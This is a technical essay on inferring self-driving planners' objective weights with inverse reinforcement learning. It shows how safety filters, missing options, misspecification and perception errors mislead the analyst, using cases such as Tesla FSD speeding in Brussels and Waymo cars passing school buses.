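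All these methods also assume that the agent pursues one objective everywhere. This is plausible for a planner because its settings are fixed, but some planners may use different weights for merging and for free driving. Combining both kinds of scene would then produce an average that describes neither. The analyst can check for this by computing the interval for the ratio of the weights separately for each kind of scene. If the interval is 0.5 to 0.8 for one kind and 1.2 to 2 for another, no single pair of weights explains both.

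### Scenarios that help people understand a car

People also infer objectives from driving, and they need informative scenes too. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted passengers to be able to predict what a self-driving car would do in situations they had not seen. An empty highway is as uninformative for passengers as for an analyst. They learn more from a merge with another car nearby, because a car whose objective mainly rewards efficiency speeds up and cuts in front, while one whose objective mainly rewards distance from others brakes and goes behind.

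Their algorithm takes the simulated car's true weights and selects up to ten scenes that should lead a viewer to infer them. To do this, it needs a model of how people learn. A perfect learner would discard every set of weights for which the car's trajectory was not exactly optimal, which is how the interval between 0.5 and 2 arose. People can't judge trajectories so finely, so Huang and colleagues tried several less strict models. In some, a trajectory that is close to optimal for a set of weights doesn't count against those weights. In others, a set of weights becomes gradually less likely the further the trajectory is from optimal for it. One version of the gradual model is mathematically the same as maximum-entropy IRL.

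In a user study, participants watched the selected scenes and then predicted the car's behaviour in new ones. They predicted significantly better after watching scenes chosen with one of the models that assume an imperfect learner than after watching scenes chosen for a perfect learner. The other imperfect-learner models did about as well as the perfect-learner model. Participants also did better when the scenes covered all the strategies the car could adopt. For an aggressive car, they needed to see the situations in which it brakes and merges behind as well as those in which it cuts in. Combining an imperfect-learner model with a requirement to cover every strategy gave the best results.

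The study measured participants' predictions rather than their knowledge of the weights, and Huang and colleagues aim only for a qualitative understanding of the trade-offs. Their algorithm also solves an easier problem than an auditor faces, because it starts from the true weights and only has to convey them. Still, the result on coverage is useful to regulators and journalists who watch demonstration drives. A few clips of a car giving way fit many different objectives, so a viewer should also ask to see when it stops giving way.

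### Logs, re-simulation and track tests

An analyst of a real planner can get varied situations from ordinary logs, from re-simulation or from a test track.

Ordinary logs contain far more driving than any test programme, in traffic that nobody staged. Most of it is uninformative, such as steady following and driving on empty highways, but the analyst can search for the useful scenes. When a scene offers two realistic options, the differences in their features give the weight ratio at which the better option changes. The scene is worth examining only if that ratio falls inside the current interval. For car-following, the useful stretches are those where the lead car brakes or accelerates. A log may still contain no suitable scene for some pair of features, and the analyst can then report only an interval for their ratio. Logs are best for showing which ratios remain uncertain and how often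 that uncertainty would matter on the road.

Re-simulation can fill these gaps. Engineers load a recorded scene, change one thing, and run the real planning software on it. They might move a cyclist outwards in steps of ten centimetres until the car passes instead of waiting. If waiting adds one second of delay, and the planner passes at 1.3 units of closeness but waits at 1.4, the ratio of the delay weight to the closeness weight lies between 1.3 and 1.4. Each run takes little effort, so the engineers can repeat the search for every pair of features and in many settings, and can record the candidates as well. This comes closest to the control that Amin and Singh assume. Re-simulation requires the planner's software, so an outsider depends on the developer's cooperation. The simulated road users may also react unrealistically, which matters most in merging and other scenes where the outcome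 depends on what others do.

A track test requires access to the vehicle but not to its code, which makes it the natural method for a regulator or consumer organisation. The tester can use a dummy cyclist, cones that leave the car with two clear options, and a lead car that follows a planned speed profile. Because the test includes the real sensors and brakes, small errors in perception may change the car's choice from one run to the next, so the tester has to repeat each scene. Every run takes time and equipment, so the choice of scenes matters much more than in simulation. The tester also has to make sure that the car treats the track like a road. If the planner relies on a detailed map that doesn't cover the track, or if its software changed after the logged drives, the test may measure a different trade-off from the one in the logs.

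The three sources work best together. An analyst can use the log to identify which ratios are uncertain, re-simulation to find scenes in which the planner's choice changes, and track tests of a few of those scenes to check whether the whole vehicle makes the same choices. None of them gives the correct ratio if the analyst is wrong about which options the planner had, for instance by assuming it could pass when a fixed rule had removed that option.

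## Hard rules, safety filters and missing options

How a planner drives depends on the weights in its objective, the candidate trajectories its generator produces, and the fixed rules that remove some of them. An analyst who has only the driven trajectories sees the combined result, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) attributes all of it to the weights. This can make the planner look more cautious or more hurried than its weights imply.

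### Two misread planners

In the cyclist example, passing at once (A) adds three units of closeness, slowing down first (B) adds one unit of closeness and one second of delay, and waiting (C) adds three seconds of delay. Suppose a planner has a weight of 3 on delay and 1 on closeness. A has the lowest cost, but a safety filter removes every candidate with more than two units of closeness before the planner compares costs, so the car takes B. Another planner has a weight of 1.5 on delay and 1 on closeness, which makes B the best option, but its generator never produces a trajectory like B, so the car takes A.

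| | Planner with a filter | Planner without option B |
|---|---|---|
| True ratio of delay weight to closeness weight | 3 | 1.5 |
| Costs of A, B and C | 3, 4 and 9 | 3, 2.5 and 4.5 |
| Options it compares | B and C | A and C |
| Choice | B | A |
| Ratio inferred from all three options | 0.5 to 2 | 2 or more |
| Ratio inferred from the real options | 0.5 or more | 1 or more |

An analyst who assumes that both planners had all three options will conclude that the filtered planner is more cautious than its weights imply and that the other is more hurried. Both inferred ranges exclude the true ratio, and more recordings of the same scene would make the analyst more confident without correcting the error. The ranges based on the options each planner actually had are wider, but they include the true ratio.

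These mistakes lead to wrong predictions. Suppose the filtered planner can pass another cyclist with 1.9 units of closeness or wait for 0.8 seconds. The analyst expects it to wait, because at any ratio below 2 the delay counts for less than 1.6 units of closeness. At the true ratio of 3 the delay counts for 2.4 units, so the car passes and gets closer to the cyclist than the analyst predicted. If the log contained both scenes, the analyst could at least notice that something was wrong. Passing here implies a ratio above 2.3, but the earlier choice of B seemed to imply a ratio of at most 2, and no pair of weights satisfies both.

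### A price, a limit and a priority

Engineers can write "keep away from cyclists" into a planner as a heavy weight, a hard constraint or a strict priority. Let $D$ be a trajectory's delay, $K$ its closeness, and $V=\max(0,K-2)$ the amount by which $K$ exceeds a limit of two units.

- With a heavy weight, the planner minimises $w_DD+w_KK+\rho V$. Exceeding the limit has a price of $\rho$ per unit, and a large enough saving in time can pay for it.
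- With a hard constraint, the planner discards every trajectory with $V>0$ and minimises $w_DD+w_KK$ over the rest.
- With a strict priority order, the planner first minimises $V$, and uses $w_DD+w_KK$ only to choose between trajectories that tie. Such an order is called lexicographic, because words in a dictionary follow the same principle: the second letter matters only when the first letters are equal. A rulebook ranks a whole list of rules in this way, for example with collisions at the top and comfort near the bottom.

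If the car never exceeds the limit in the log, a penalty, a filter and a priority order can all explain its driving. With weights of 3 and 1, B's cost is one higher than A's, so the planner takes B whenever the penalty $\rho$ is above 1. A penalty of 1.1 therefore leads to the same choice as a penalty of 1,000, a filter or a priority order. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) restates the general result. A constraint's multiplier measures how much the cost would fall if the limit were slightly looser. If the penalty is at least as large as the largest multiplier, every solution of the constrained problem also solves the penalized problem.

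Adding $V$ to the list of features does not measure $\rho$, because the log contains no violations. The maximum-entropy model always assigns violations some probability, so the search keeps raising the weight on $V$ for as long as it runs. A weight that keeps growing suggests a constraint, though the planner could equally have a large but finite weight on $V$. If the method also penalizes large weights, the search stops, but at a value that depends on that penalty.

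A log can distinguish a finite penalty from a hard limit only if it includes a scene where obeying the limit incurs a very large penalty. Suppose the car can pass a cyclist at once with three units of closeness or wait for $d$ seconds with none. The total penalty is $3+\rho$ for passing and $3d$ for waiting. With $\rho=10$, the car passes if it would otherwise have to wait more than 4.3 seconds, while a car with a hard constraint or a priority order keeps waiting. Each wait gives a lower bound on $\rho$, and only a violation can give an upper bound. But if the planner looks just four seconds ahead, no plan can include more than four seconds of waiting, so any $\rho$ above 9 works exactly like a hard limit in this scene. The two could behave differently if engineers lengthened the horizon.

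A tester can distinguish a hard constraint from a priority order only in a scene where every option breaks the limit. Suppose another vehicle pulls out, and the car can either brake, with 2.5 units of closeness and four seconds of delay, or carry on, with three units and no delay. Under a priority order, the car brakes because that exceeds the limit by less. Under a heavy weight, it brakes only if $\rho$ is above 23. A hard constraint rules out both options, so the car uses its fallback. The fallback may also be to brake, as in PDM-Closed, so the tester also needs a scene where braking exceeds the limit by more than carrying on does, perhaps because a motorcycle is close behind. Such scenes are rare on the road and dangerous to stage, so the practical way to run these tests is in simulation.

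### Who decides in DriveIRL

The self-driving car developer Motional has published two planners that divide the choice of trajectory among several components. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, which drove a car in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. A hand-written generator proposes 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, with constant accelerations ranging from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s². A safety filter removes some of them, a neural network scores the rest, and the car follows the highest-scoring one.

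DriveIRL's network learned its scores by maximum-entropy IRL from about 556 hours of human driving, so an analyst who applied IRL to its log would be trying to recover a reward that was itself learned by IRL. The score is a weighted sum of six numbers, one each for features such as time to collision, jerk and the speed limit. But the network adjusts each number according to the other features, so even the six learned weights don't give a fixed rate at which it trades jerk for speed.

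The filter tests each candidate against a case in which the vehicle ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s², while the automated car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², with a limit on jerk. It keeps the candidate only if the gap never falls below 1.5 metres. If both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, the one ahead stops after 14.3 metres and the automated car after 33.5 metres, so the starting gap must be about 21 metres, including the 1.5-metre minimum. At any shorter gap, the filter removes the candidate that holds a steady speed and all the faster ones. The car then drops back, however highly the network scores keeping up with traffic, and an analyst who doesn't know about the filter will interpret this as a heavy penalty on following closely.

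Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, tested a later version of DriveIRL with and without the filter, using the same scoring network both times, which directly measures this effect.

| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per difficult cut-in, simulated | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Smallest time gap in those scenes | 0.67 s | 1.02 s |
| Comfort score in those scenes | 0.86 | 0.75 |
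| Road miles per safety takeover | 1.43 | 6.76 |
| Road miles per report of slow driving | 5.85 | 2.84 |
| Road miles per report of discomfort | 1.74 | 1.05 |

An analyst would infer from the second column that the planner puts more weight on distance and less on comfort and progress. The road figures come from fewer than 100 miles per version and rely on the judgement of the people in the car. The simulated figures show the same pattern for distance and comfort, and Phan-Minh and colleagues found smaller differences in the same direction in their own simulations.

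Tomov and colleagues blame the loss of comfort on missing options. The generator's proposals mostly accelerate or brake too much for the situation, and once the filter has removed the unsafe ones, the remainder may not include a gentle way to slow down. Phan-Minh and colleagues had judged their own generator's coverage to be good, because the candidate nearest to a human's trajectory was on average very close to it. Their figures still show a cost. The human drives scored 0.962 for comfort, the nearest candidates 0.880, and the trajectories that the network chose 0.851. About three quarters of the gap between the network and the humans was therefore already present in the candidates that best matched the human drives. (A more comfortable candidate may have existed further from the human's path.)

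The name "DriveIRL" is used for planners both with and without a safety filter. In the 2022 paper, the filter is part of the design. In the 2025 paper, "DriveIRL" means the version without it, and the filtered version is called DriveIRL-Safe. The 2025 paper also uses a different generator, which aims for preset distances along the road with as little jerk as possible. Switching off the filter would not remove all of its influence. To train the network, Phan-Minh and colleagues replaced each human trajectory with the nearest candidate that had passed a safety check. When they skipped the check, the simulated collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.036, so the network had evidently learned some of its caution from the check.

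### Two objectives in TreeIRL

TreeIRL replaces DriveIRL's generator with a tree search. The search builds possible eight-second futures in half-second steps, choosing at each step among five rates of change of acceleration. It explores the more promising branches more often. After 400 rounds, it sends 100 candidates from the most visited branches to a network trained on 1,360 hours of human driving, which selects the most human-like one.

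The search has its own cost function, and Tomov and colleagues give the weights: 0.05 on squared jerk, 0.2 on squared acceleration, 0.1 on the difference from the speed limit, and 10 each on collisions and on clearance below two metres. They describe no separate safety filter, so the search can trade safety against speed and comfort. Coming half a metre inside the two-metre buffer for one step adds $10\times0.5^2=2.5$ to the cost, the same as driving 5 metres per second below the speed limit for five steps. The collision term grows with the square of the difference in speed, so a fast collision adds a very large penalty and a very slow one adds a fairly small penalty. DriveIRL-Safe, by contrast, would discard any candidate that failed its safety check, however much time it saved.

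A log of TreeIRL's driving therefore reflects two objectives. Tomov and colleagues explain that the search in effect selects the kind of behaviour, such as slowing down, and the network selects the most natural version of it. The written weights should mostly determine whether the car yields to a vehicle cutting in, while the network should mostly determine how smoothly it yields. When the car drove the search's top candidate without using the network, the test team reported jerky driving every 2.8 miles, compared with every 13.4 miles for the full planner. An analyst who fitted one cost function to each log would conclude that the weight on jerk had changed, although the search used the same weights both times.

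TreeIRL's search plans only the car's speed along the centre of the lane, so no candidate has the car move over to give a cyclist more room. The log therefore provides no evidence of how much delay the planner would accept to do so.

### Slightly wrong assumptions

Filters and missing options are special cases of misspecification, a mismatch between how the analyst assumes the planner chooses and how it actually chooses. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches still lead to a reward with the right optimal behaviour. An analyst who assumes that the agent always acts optimally is guaranteed such a reward only if that assumption is exactly right. The Boltzmann-rational model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, tolerates far more mismatches. It gives the right optimal behaviour as long as the agent takes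 the best action in each situation more often than any other. It also tolerates a wrong guess about how random the agent is.

The filtered planner in the cyclist example fails this condition because it never takes A, even though its cost function ranks A first. Skalse and Abate also cite work by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, which showed that an analyst's mistakes about the available options can have catastrophic consequences.

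None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even values close to the true ones do not guarantee similar optimal behaviour. In 2023 they had presumed that close values would lead to similar behaviour. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which they call very large.

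Potential shaping shows how a tiny error can have such an effect. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of $\gamma_2$ treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ by $\gamma_2\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)$, and may report either one. If the planner's real discount factor is $\gamma_1$, we can split this difference into two parts:

$$\gamma_2\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)=\big[\gamma_1\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\big]+(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)\,\Phi(x')$$

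The part in brackets has no effect on the planner's behaviour, but the last term does. If the discount factors differ by only 0.01 and $\Phi$ is 1,000 times as large as the ordinary rewards, the last term is ten times as large as those rewards and dominates the reward the analyst reports.

This is a worst case, and both papers acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may remove the damaging examples. A weighted sum of four features, for instance, cannot represent an enormous arbitrary $\Phi$. Some evidence also suggests that errors usually shrink as the mismatch does. In a longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models led to smaller ones. For an analyst with a short feature list, the theorems are a reason to vary the assumed discount factor and dynamics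 and check how much the ratios change.

### Horizon, replanning and controller lag

The discount factor is a minor problem for TreeIRL's search. It is 0.99 per step, so a cost in the last of the 16 steps still counts 86% as much as one in the first. If an analyst ignores discounting when comparing a plan that has more delay at every step with one that has more closeness at every step, the inferred ratio will be off by at most 16%. With a factor of 0.9, the last step would count only 21% as much as the first, and the error could be large.

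The planning horizon can matter much more. Suppose passing a cyclist adds three units of closeness within the next few seconds, and waiting adds half a second of delay for every second spent behind the cyclist. A planner with a four-second horizon counts two seconds of delay, so it waits if the ratio of its delay weight to its closeness weight is below 1.5. If the analyst assumes an eight-second horizon, waiting seems to add four seconds of delay, and the same choice implies a ratio below 0.75. The analyst would then infer far too low a ratio for a planner whose true ratio is 1.2.

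Replanning makes this worse. In every cycle the planner compares the same options, and it stays where it is because two seconds of delay carry a smaller penalty than three units of closeness. After 30 seconds it has lost 15 seconds, although no plan it considered contained more than two seconds of delay. An analyst who treats the half-minute as a single decision will infer a ratio below 0.2. Cutting the log into segments the same length as the planner's plans avoids most of this error.

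Controller lag is an error in the assumed dynamics, since the car follows the plan late. Tomov and colleagues found an example when they tried two programs for turning plans into drivable trajectories. Lab2Car took 73 milliseconds on average, and a simpler smoother took 15.

| Road miles per harsh braking event | With Lab2Car | With the smoother |
|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 40.8 | 8.7 |
| Tree search alone | 5.2 | 9.2 |

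They suspect that the tree search did worse with Lab2Car because it plans each cycle as if the car had already carried out the previous command. While Lab2Car was still processing a gentle braking command, the search ran several more times and commanded slightly harder braking each time. By the time Lab2Car caught up, the latest command looked like an emergency stop. DriveIRL plans from the car's measured motion, so the delay did not build up this way. The samples are small, with only one harsh braking event for DriveIRL with Lab2Car. But if the explanation is right, the same weights produced gentler or harsher driving depending on the downstream software. An analyst who looked only at the executed trajectories would conclude that the planner gave little weight to comfort.

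### Inferring weights and limits together

Constrained IRL infers the limits as well as the weights. If the planner never chooses an option that its weights make likely, that is evidence of a limit. If an analyst already knew from other scenes that the filtered planner's weights were 3 and 1, the maximum-entropy model would predict A in 73% of encounters with the cyclist. The chance of seeing no A in ten encounters would then be about two in a million, so a rule against A would be a much better explanation than chance.

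The method needs those other scenes because, from the cyclist scene alone, a lower weight on delay explains the missing As just as well as a limit does. It makes sense to first estimate the weights from scenes where no option comes near a suspected limit, and then look for options that score well under those weights but that the planner never takes. If the car often accepts 1.9 units of closeness but never accepts 2.1, however long the delay, the limit probably lies between the two. The theory for hard limits is less developed than for ordinary IRL. Rickenbach and colleagues say that IRL researchers have only recently turned to safety constraints, and Skalse and Abate leave environments with constraints to future work.

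Even a known limit can cause trouble when the data are noisy. A noisy measurement practically never lies exactly at the limit, so the standard method of inverse optimal control sets every multiplier to zero and estimates the weights as if there were no constraint. Rickenbach and colleagues replace the constraint with a price on violations and average that price over the noise, which turns the sharp threshold into a gradual one:

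$$\Psi=\sigma\,p(\mu/\sigma)+\mu\,P(\mu/\sigma)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average distance beyond the limit (negative if the car stays within it), $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in that direction, and $p$ and $P$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. A measurement slightly to either side of the limit now counts as partly constrained, and the noise determines how gradual the threshold is.

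Rickenbach and colleagues tested the method on a simulated small car with a limit on how fast it could turn its wheels. The true weights lay between 3 and 10. With 5% noise in the recorded inputs, the typical error was 373 for the standard method and 0.25 for the new one. A simpler correction, which treats every measurement beyond the limit as exactly at it, had an error of 3.2, though it did slightly better than the new method in an easier task with a mass on a spring. They then introduced a small error in the dynamics by assuming a car length up to 5% too long or too short. With almost no noise, this alone gave the standard method an error of 2.7 and the new one an error of 0.45. For this linear cost, the error in the dynamics did far less damage than overlooking the constraint. However, all three methods were given the constraint's exact form, which an outsider rarely knows.

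### Accounting for the options

An analyst who does not know which options the planner had can average over the possibilities. Suppose a car takes A, and the analyst gives a 30% probability that its generator could not produce B. Suppose also that before seeing the log the analyst considers all ratios between 0 and 4 equally likely. Choosing A requires a ratio of at least 2 if B was available, and at least 1 if it was not. The probability of a ratio between 1 and 2 is then $0.3/(0.3+2)$, or 13%, whereas assuming that B was available would rule it out.

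The probability after several observations depends on why B is missing. If B were missing by chance, independently each time, five choices of A would reduce the 13% to about 0.1%. But a generator that cannot produce B will fail every time, so five choices of A give no more evidence about B than one, and the probability should stay at 13%. An analyst who treats these failures as independent will be overconfident in the wrong conclusion.

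If the developer logs the candidate set, analysts don't have to guess which options the planner considered. For each cycle, the log would need to include the candidates that the generator produced, which ones each rule removed, and the scores of the rest. The removed candidates show the limits directly, and the remaining ones give the inequalities for the weights. TreeIRL's 100 candidates at ten cycles a second come to 1,000 trajectories a second, far fewer than for planners that rank thousands of candidates per cycle. Storing the inputs and rerunning the generator later takes less storage, but the rerun has to match the original software version and any randomness. TreeIRL's search breaks ties with small random numbers, so a rerun may produce different candidates unless the log includes the random seed.

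With such a log, an analyst can report separately which options the planner had, which limits applied to them, and what trade-offs it made among the rest. For TreeIRL, this report would still omit the trade-offs inside the search, which determine which candidates the network scores. The analyst could read those trade-offs from the code, or infer them by also treating the branches that the search rejected as options. The logged features also come from the planner's own estimate of the scene, so a candidate with two metres of clearance in the log may have had only one on the road.

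## What the planner believed and what it was told

A planner acts on its estimate of the scene. Even one with a heavy weight on closeness will pass a cyclist at one metre if its perception software estimates the gap at two metres. An analyst who measures the real distance, perhaps from a roadside camera, will infer a low weight on closeness. The wrong estimate is a confounder, meaning something that influenced the planner's choice but is missing from the analyst's data, so the analyst mistakes its effect for a preference. Instructions from the driver's settings, a remote operator or a police officer can also be confounders.

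### Two models of one choice

Let $s$ be the true scene, $\tau$ the trajectory, $m$ the instructions in force, and $b$ the planner's belief, which is shorthand for the values that perception, mapping and prediction software pass to the planner. An analyst can model the choice as depending on the true scene, or on the belief and the instructions:

$$P(\tau\mid s)=\frac{e^{-C(\tau,s)}}{Z(s)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(\tau\mid b,m)=\frac{e^{-C_m(\tau,b)}}{Z_m(b)}$$

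The model on the left computes the features from what was really there. The one on the right computes them from what the software estimated, and allows an instruction to change the weights. The right-hand model is closer to how a planner works, but an analyst with only trajectories and surroundings can't fit it. What such an analyst observes is an average over beliefs and instructions:

$$P(\tau\mid s)=\sum_{b,m}P(b,m\mid s)\,P(\tau\mid b,m)$$

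A planner with a high weight on closeness and poor perception can produce the same average as one with a low weight and good perception.

If the planner overestimates distances as often as it underestimates them, its choices look more erratic, which lowers all the inferred weights by about the same factor and leaves their ratios roughly unchanged. Errors that mostly go in one direction change the ratios. Random errors in the analyst's own measurements also change the ratios, because they weaken the apparent link between a feature and the planner's choices.

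### Thirty on the sign, fifty on the screen

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches and remains responsible. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested it on one new Model 3 between 20 and 22 July 2026 (dates from The Brussels Times, *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*). The group's summary, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), reports that the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested in the Brussels region. Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* gives the count as 16 of 29. It also explains that 44 km/h, which several outlets presented as the car's average speed, is the average of the top speeds recorded on the stretches where the car exceeded the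 limit.

If the planner had the correct limit of 30 km/h, each second at 44 km/h added 3.9 units of speeding, where one unit is one metre per second above the limit for one second. The car also travelled 3.9 metres further in that second than it would have at 30, which saved 0.47 seconds. Choosing 44 would then imply that the planner's objective gives a unit of speeding less weight than 0.12 seconds of delay. But if the planner was working with a limit of 50, driving at 44 involved no speeding, and the choice can't be used to infer the weight on speeding.

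Several observations suggest that the car drove too fast because it had the wrong limit. Its screen often briefly showed a limit of 30 just read from a sign, then switched to 50 as the limit in force. According to Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*, the switch came a few seconds later without a new sign, and the car changed speed to match. A conventional sign reader in a Citroën C3 got every limit right on the same stretches, so the signs were legible. The Tesla's error therefore probably arose after it had read the sign, in whatever software decides which limit applies.

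The published totals still do not rule out a low weight on the speed limit. The screen showed a wrong limit on about 90% of the stretches, which would be 26 of 29, so two very different planners could have produced the same result.

| | Exceeded 30 where the screen was wrong (26 stretches) | Exceeded 30 where the screen was right (3 stretches) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys 30 when it has the right limit | 16 | 0 | 16 |
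| Ignores 30 even when it has the right limit | 13 | 3 | 16 |

To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know how the car drove on the three stretches where the screen was right, and even that would be weak evidence. The planner may also have used a different value from the one on the screen.

Another possibility is that the car was keeping up with other traffic. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), Tesla said in a study published earlier in September that cars using FSD match the speed of surrounding traffic and do not speed excessively. The Czech transport ministry had asked about a function that matches surrounding traffic when the software has low confidence in the speed limit it recognised. The Belgian testers had switched off a setting called Contextual Max Speed, which may be the same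 function. They also found more speeding in free-flowing traffic, on 59% of clearly marked stretches, with an average top speed of nearly 46 km/h. A car that sped only to keep up with the vehicle ahead would not speed more when traffic was flowing freely.

Driving too slowly would be better evidence of a wrong belief about the limit than speeding, because a low weight on the limit cannot make a car drive too slowly. An account of 100 days with FSD, published by the University of Queensland (2026), describes a car obeying a school-zone limit in the evening, long after it had ceased to apply. The drivers also had to intervene more than 90% of the time at school zones and other limits that apply only at certain hours. This suggests that the car had trouble working out which limit was in force, although the account comes from another country and does not show what went wrong in Brussels.

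The Tesla also tried several times to overtake cyclists on designated cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to do so. Johanna.be found the car generally careful and courteous towards cyclists, but it did not display the correct speed limit on any of the six cycle streets tested. The planner may have treated these as ordinary streets, where overtaking is legal, so the attempts do not necessarily show that its objective gives little weight to cyclists.

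To settle the question, an analyst would need the log of the speed limit passed to the planner in each planning cycle, with its source (sign, map or traffic) and the software's confidence in it. The analyst would keep only the cycles in which this limit was 30 and check whether the car still exceeded it. For the cycle streets, the analyst would need the logged street type instead. Outsiders can approximate the speed limit data by filming the screen, as the Belgian testers did.

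### A question about a school bus

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, even when approaching from the opposite direction on an undivided road. Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly had trouble with this rule in Austin. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account of one case.

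On the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, four before the agent replied and one following the Waymo. Nobody crashed, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

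A bystander's video would show a car that stops, waits and then breaks the law. An analyst with only the video might infer that the planner puts a moderate penalty on passing a school bus, and that the growing delay eventually outweighed it. That inference does not hold given the question and reply in the log. Once the software treated the signals as inactive, driving on broke no rule that applied under that assumption, so the choice gives no evidence about the penalty.

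It may still show how the software combines an agent's answer with its own observations. Suppose agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If the car's software had put the probability of active signals at 50%, a "No" should have lowered it to 5%. If it had started at 95%, the same answer should have lowered it only to 50%. With a penalty of 100 for passing an active bus and 20 for waiting, the car should go in the first case, where the expected penalty for passing is 5, and stay in the second, where it is 50. The log fields that matter are therefore the agent's reply and the estimated probability, before and after it, that the signals were active. If the estimate was 95% beforehand and the car went anyway, Waymo had designed the software to defer heavily to its agents. That would be important to report, but it is different from giving children's safety a low weight.

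Waymo gave another explanation for earlier violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the company's December 2025 recall document, which says that engineers designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. While yielding to a bus, the software could class the car as blocking the bus and move it off to clear the road. On this account, the cars were following a goal that engineers had written into the code, but in a situation where it should not have applied. Someone who saw only the driving would have guessed that the planner put too much weight on saving time. To tell these explanations apart, the log would need to record whether the software had classed the car as impeding another vehicle, and which one.

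The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo had updated the whole fleet by November 2025, so this explanation should not apply to the January case if the update worked as intended. NHTSA is examining whether it did. The agency said on 9 November 2026 that it had opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query is also meant to identify the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

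Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports a further case on 25 March. These cases need not all have the same cause. Some may have come from agents' answers, some from the rule about impeding, and others from perception. An analyst who inferred a single penalty for passing school buses from all these cases might get a number that doesn't describe any of them.

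### An officer who disappears from view

Waymo issued another recall in November 2026 to improve how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November.

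The short public account does not explain how the obstruction contributed to the collision, and several sequences are possible. The software may have dropped the officer's instruction once it could no longer detect the officer, and gone back to following the traffic lights. It may have kept the last instruction it detected after the officer had changed it. Or it may have correctly registered that the officer was still in charge, but given the instruction too little weight relative to making progress. If the car moved off against the officer's wishes, a trajectory log would look the same in all three cases.

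To decide between them, the analyst needs a record of the officer as a tracked object, including when the software last detected the officer, and a field showing whether the traffic light, the officer or neither was in control. Both have to cover more than the moment of the choice. The procedure for maximum-entropy IRL cuts the log into segments of a few seconds, and the officer's gesture may fall in an earlier segment than the movement it should have governed. An analyst who treats each segment separately will then see an unexplained choice. The planner's belief depends on what the software had stored, so the analyst has to reconstruct that belief from the whole encounter or read it from the log.

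### Driver-selected speed profiles

Some instructions apply for a whole trip. Tesla drivers can choose a driving profile and a speed offset, which adds a percentage to the limit. In the Belgian test the profile was Standard and the offset was zero, so the testers had not asked the car to exceed the limit. With an offset of 50%, a car that correctly recognised a 30 km/h limit could have driven at 45 km/h on the driver's instruction.

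A log that mixes profiles can be misleading even when each profile has fixed weights. Suppose a car exceeds the speed limit on every trip with a fast profile and on no trip with a calm one. Its owner uses the fast profile for 80% of trips on empty roads and 20% of trips in heavy traffic, so the car speeds on the same percentage of trips in each condition. The owner's choice of profile accounts for the whole difference, but an analyst whose log lacks the profile field may conclude that the planner puts more weight on the limit when other cars are near.

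The remedy is to log the profile, the offset and the time of every change, and to infer a separate set of weights for each profile. Weights averaged across the fleet would depend on which profiles drivers chose. Developers remain responsible even when drivers choose the profile, because engineers decide what each profile permits, as Tesla's recall over rolling stops at stop signs showed.

Profiles are also useful for testing because the analyst can set them. If the speed limit was holding the car back, raising the offset from 0 to 10% on the same road should raise the car's speed in proportion. If the speed doesn't change, something else was determining it, such as the curve of the road or a wrong value for the limit.

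### Situations that never reach the log

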